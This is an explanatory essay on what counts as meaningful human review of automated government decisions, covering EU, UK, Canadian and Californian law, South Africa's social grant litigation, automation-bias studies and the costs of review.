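Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, calls this wording a long-standing concern. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities said that token gestures do not count as human involvement. They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

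The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a loan that is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that it took no decisions, because each bank made up its own mind. The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as the National Law Review explains. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", even if people took part, and this fact seems to have mattered most. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies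 even if nobody invokes it. One exception lets governments authorise automated decisions by law if they add safeguards.

The same reasoning could apply to a fraud unit that scores claimants for a benefits office. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove strong reliance. The Wisconsin bail judge agreed with the recommendation nearly as often without seeing it. Poland's clerks, who almost never changed a profile, look like a much clearer case. Unfavourable scores also need to be examined separately, because a bank that refuses everyone with a low score may refuse many people with high scores too, and its overall rate of agreement wouldn't show that a low score always leads to refusal.

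Adding a human reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer also applies a single number. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, discusses an earlier case in which officials, using no software, refused protection to someone fleeing an armed conflict because casualties were too small a share of the area's population. The CJEU warned that relying on such a figure, without a full assessment of the circumstances, could deprive people of protection they needed.

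### Europe's AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has an article on human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

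Most of this is a duty on the provider, usually the company that builds the system, to make oversight possible. The agency that uses the system also has duties. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), which compares 37 British and European policy documents, notes that Article 26(2) requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) still argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen but does not control how many files a reviewer must finish in a day.

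None of these duties yet applies to a benefits office. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a regulation the European Union adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which cover most government decisions about individuals. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a scoring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply with Article 14, though Article 22 already applies.

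### Definitions in Britain, Canada and California

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Since February 2026, agencies have been allowed to take most significant decisions without such involvement, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

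If an agency can show that its staff were meaningfully involved from the start, it doesn't owe the person those safeguards under the Act. Minimal human involvement that passes this test could therefore leave someone with fewer rights than full automation would. Whether it passes depends largely on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "meaningful", though ministers can also make regulations that specify what counts.

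The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, set a fairly demanding standard in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Yorke also found practical advice for public bodies, including a government testing framework that recommends checking whether override mechanisms work and whether non-technical staff can spot errors.

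Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers software that only assists an official, which avoids much of the argument over "solely". The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. California's privacy regulator has written one of the more exact definitions of human involvement, which businesses must apply from January 2027. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The California rule doesn't bind government agencies, but a legislature could easily copy it for them.

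### South Africa's relief grant

A dispute over a South African welfare grant shows how a person can have the right to appeal to a human tribunal and still get no real review. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults under 60 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly eight million people. Software checks each applicant against government records, such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also checks how much money reached the applicant's bank account that month, and refuses the grant if the total exceeds R624.

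Suppose a woman earned R400 from odd jobs and her brother sent her R300 to buy medicine for their mother. Her deposits came to R700, so the software refused her, although she had only R400 to live on. She could appeal to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. But the regulations barred her from submitting evidence she had not included with her application, and the online form had nowhere to upload her brother's message or the pharmacy receipt. So although the tribunal had the authority to reverse the refusal, it could not consider her evidence that the R300 was for medicine.

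In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court declared both kinds of check unconstitutional. The government's records were out of date, and he thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct them. The bank check treated every deposit as income, including money held for someone else, and ignored that some families share an account. He concluded that the government kept using these checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, and that this breached the rights to equality and social assistance.

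The judge's order defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and allowed people to apply at an office. It also let appellants submit new evidence, by deleting "not" from the rule that they "may not" do so. The state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The judge did not order the state to have an official decide every application, and he even objected to the "unfettered discretion" that officials had when the bank and database results conflicted.

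Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the digital process for a drastic fall in successful applications. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the regulations introduced that April also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software can't have caused the whole fall.

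The government appealed, and the North Gauteng High Court sent the entire judgment to the Supreme Court of Appeal because of its importance to the poorest people in the country. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, counsel for the welfare agency accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. But the organisations that brought the case argued that the system's figures were a "massive red flag" for a failure of the whole system (Roberts, 2026). allAfrica (2026) describes the appeal process as repeating the same checks that had produced the refusal.

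The court reserved judgment. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that on 25 November the welfare department was still waiting for the ruling and had put its plans for a permanent income grant on hold.

### Authority and competence

Most of the legal tests require a reviewer who can change the result and is competent to judge it, and several require the reviewer to have information beyond the system's output. For serious decisions, some also require the review to happen before anyone suffers the consequences. None sets a minimum time per case, although a reviewer without enough time can make little use of that authority, competence or information.

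Reviewers may have formal authority to change a decision but find it hard to use in practice. Smuha describes how Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks from 2006. The system treated almost any slip in the process, such as missing a caseworker's telephone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and people lost their benefits. Caseworkers could see what had happened but couldn't easily correct it. Allegheny County's staff faced a similar but milder obstacle, because they needed a supervisor's approval to refuse a mandatory investigation.

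Competence depends partly on training. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing a problem that the aid had failed to report. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. These results raise doubts about the AI Act's reliance on awareness of automation bias and, for some uses of biometric identification, on two people confirming a match.

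Vigilance may also decline after training. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on an assistant that gave direct answers without supporting their deliberation. When it later gave incorrect guidance, they missed even obvious errors. This is a brief account in an opinion article, so it is hard to say how large the effect was. But it suggests that agencies should keep testing reviewers after they have got used to a system. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A benefits office could add a few cases with known errors to each reviewer's queue, as long as it corrected any missed errors before they affected anyone.

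### Minutes per case

An extreme example of hurried review comes from Cigna, a private insurer. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals of payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had already checked the treatments against a list, and the doctors could reject the claims in batches. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and helped it pay routine claims faster. The doctors had the authority and medical training that most legal tests demand, but they can't have read the files in that time.

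Extra time seems to help people resist a wrong answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022), participants predicted students' results with the help of a model that was sometimes wrong. Those who had more time for a case were more likely to move away from the model's mistakes. The effect is in the expected direction, but a difference of a few seconds in an online experiment is little guide to how long a benefits file needs.

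Outsiders can often work out how much time reviewers have for each case. If an agency has ten reviewers who each spend 130 hours a month on this task, and sends them 26,000 cases in that time, they have an average of three minutes per case. A court or auditor could compare that figure with the length of an average file before asking anyone whether the review was meaningful.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

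Douglas County's caseworkers were supposed to reach a view before opening the score, and experiments outside government suggest the order matters. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with help from an AI system. Having to record a provisional answer first seems to have made them more independent but also more stubborn. They were less likely to agree with the system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

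In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace the carbohydrates in photographed meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to request it. All three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency that chose its software based on staff preference might well pick the design that made staff least careful.

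Whether an agency should make its officials decide a case before they see the model's output depends on what it wants from them. If their job is to catch the model's errors, writing down their own view first gives them something to compare with the output. If the model is much more accurate than they are, deciding first will lead them to reject a lot of good advice.

### Explanations a reviewer can check

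*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that no amount of human involvement can justify using opaque software. A judge who receives a risk score without the reasons for it can't tell how much weight it deserves, or whether it already includes a fact the judge is about to count again. The paper's main safeguard therefore comes before any human review, and is to refuse to use tools that haven't been shown to take the right considerations into account.

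Smuha quotes an analysis which found that several weights in Idaho's system for setting disabled adults' care budgets changed the budget in the wrong direction. Recording an additional neurological impairment reduced a person's budget by $8,095, and recording a need for help with eating reduced it by $5,715. Any assessor who saw those two weights would have known that something was wrong, but would have had little reason to suspect it from the final budget alone.

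Explanations don't reliably make people more critical, though. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Spatola cites research from Stanford in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a good reason to check. An explanation such as "Two deposits, of R400 and R300, put this applicant over the limit" is easy to check, because a reviewer can compare it with a bank statement in seconds and ask what the R300 was for. A chart showing that "financial stability" contributed 12 points to a score is much harder to check.

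Giving reviewers more information doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. In a 1943 study described in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, university counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students. They had interviews, personality tests and other material, but leaned too heavily on school rank and an aptitude test. These two facts accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' actual grades and 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. A simple formula using only those two facts predicted grades slightly better than the counsellors did. Giving officials the whole file makes a real review possible, but they may still look mainly at the statistical score.

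### When only disagreement needs a reason

Having to answer for a decision can make people more careful. In another flight simulation, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An agency that holds its officials to account mainly for speed shouldn't expect the same effect.

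Many systems require officials to give reasons only when they disagree with the software. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend people for enforcement action, among other things. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in 2024. Officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but they could accept one without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that they had updated the case. The government responded that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits.

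A little algebra shows how such a design can change decisions even when officials are conscientious. Suppose a reviewer believes that a yes-or-no output has a probability q of being wrong. Getting the case right is worth b minutes of effort to her, and disagreeing takes k minutes longer than agreeing. If she overrides the output she is right with probability q, and if she accepts it she is right with probability 1 − q. She will therefore override only if b × (2q − 1) is greater than k, which means:

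q > ½ + k/(2b)

If disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing, a reviewer overrides the output whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if she would spend up to 20 minutes to get a decision right, and explaining an override takes eight, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure that the output is wrong. She therefore accepts outputs that she thinks are 60% likely to be mistakes. Smuha adds that targets for handling files quickly also push officials towards accepting the output.

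The asymmetry has some merit. People who worry about noise in human judgement, or about clinicians who see exceptions too often, would want an official to have a good reason before departing from an accurate score. Smuha also acknowledges that the extra step could deter corrupt or unlawful decisions. But the asymmetry is a poor design if the agency has promised the public that its reviewers will catch the software's errors.

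An agency could require a short written reason for every decision. Or it could require one only for decisions that harm someone, such as refusing a benefit or ordering a detention, even when the software recommended them. The second rule would take staff time only in the cases where the person most needs an explanation. Officials might paste in the same sentence each time, so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons.

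### Which cases reach the reviewer

Even an excellent reviewer can correct only the cases they receive. To save time, an agency may send reviewers only the outputs with lower confidence scores. Yorke tested such a rule with GPT-4o, which sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The rule sent an output to a human if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. She ran the task in eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples.

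The configurations were about equally accurate, at between 68.2% and 70.3% agreement with human coders. But the share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Two of the configurations show what this could mean in practice:

| | Flagged for review | Accuracy, all outputs | Accuracy, unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons step by step before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

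If the human coders are right, roughly 300 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong in both the default configuration and the one with step-by-step reasoning. Reviewers would see about 200 of those errors with the default, but only about five with step-by-step reasoning. An agency could switch from one to the other in an afternoon without changing its published policy of having a human review uncertain outputs.

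Part of this gap comes from how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons first, the score may reflect its confidence in a word that comes before the final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning makes models overconfident, but an agency could easily make the same choice without noticing. The study also used a fairly old model, sorted questions rather than people, and did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged cases.

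A reviewer who saw only the cases on which different configurations disagree would miss cases where the configurations all agree but a human would not. In the same data, the eight configurations disagreed about 291 questions. For another 191, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases takes little work and helps protect against this. Suppose an agency lets 50,000 decisions through without review, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 500 of them at random should find about ten errors, and will almost certainly find at least one. The other 990 or so errors would remain uncorrected, but the agency would know that they exist. If the errors it found had something in common, such as deposits that belonged to a relative, it could search for the rest.

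### What a real review costs

All of this takes staff time, which agencies usually buy the software to save. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to decide a case without help, and 15 minutes to review an automated decision properly. If officials review every case, the agency saves five minutes per case and still has to pay for the software. If officials also have to form their own view before seeing the output, the review may take the full 20 minutes and save no time.

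The agency saves more time when it reviews fewer cases. It saves 14.6 minutes per case when 36% are flagged, as in Yorke's default configuration, and 19.9 minutes when only 0.9% are. A manager with a budget to meet therefore has a reason to prefer the lower rate, even though it leaves nearly all the errors undetected. Whoever sets the routing rule should probably not also be responsible for the savings target.

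In South Africa, counsel for the welfare agency told the appeal court that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". That would be hard to dispute if officials had to review every case each month. About 15 million people are in the system, and spending ten minutes a month on each would take 2.5 million hours, or the work of nearly 17,000 officials. But the High Court had not ordered such a review. Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations that brought the case, replied that the order on applications would only give new applicants who couldn't apply online the option of applying in person.

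Reviewing only disputed refusals would cost far less. If 300,000 people a month disputed a refusal and each case took 15 minutes, the agency would need about 500 officials. If an official's time costs R200 an hour, each review would cost R50. If one dispute in seven was justified, the state would spend R350 on staff for each wrong refusal it corrected, slightly less than one month's grant. That seems a reasonable price when the person may otherwise go without the money for many months.

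The timing of the review also matters. Judge Twala pointed out that even a better appeal would leave applicants waiting, and winning an appeal in July doesn't help someone buy food this month if they need the R370 now. Reviewing a refusal before it takes effect avoids that harm but delays the agency's decision. Paying people while they wait also protects them, but the state will lose some money to people who don't qualify and can't repay it. The case for prior review is much stronger in decisions about detention, because there may be no adequate way to compensate someone afterwards.

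The Treasury's warning that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year is based on a higher grant and a higher income limit, not on the wages of people who check mistakes. Brickhill argued that if the government can't afford to support everyone who qualifies, it should openly change the criteria rather than rely on databases that exclude people who meet them.
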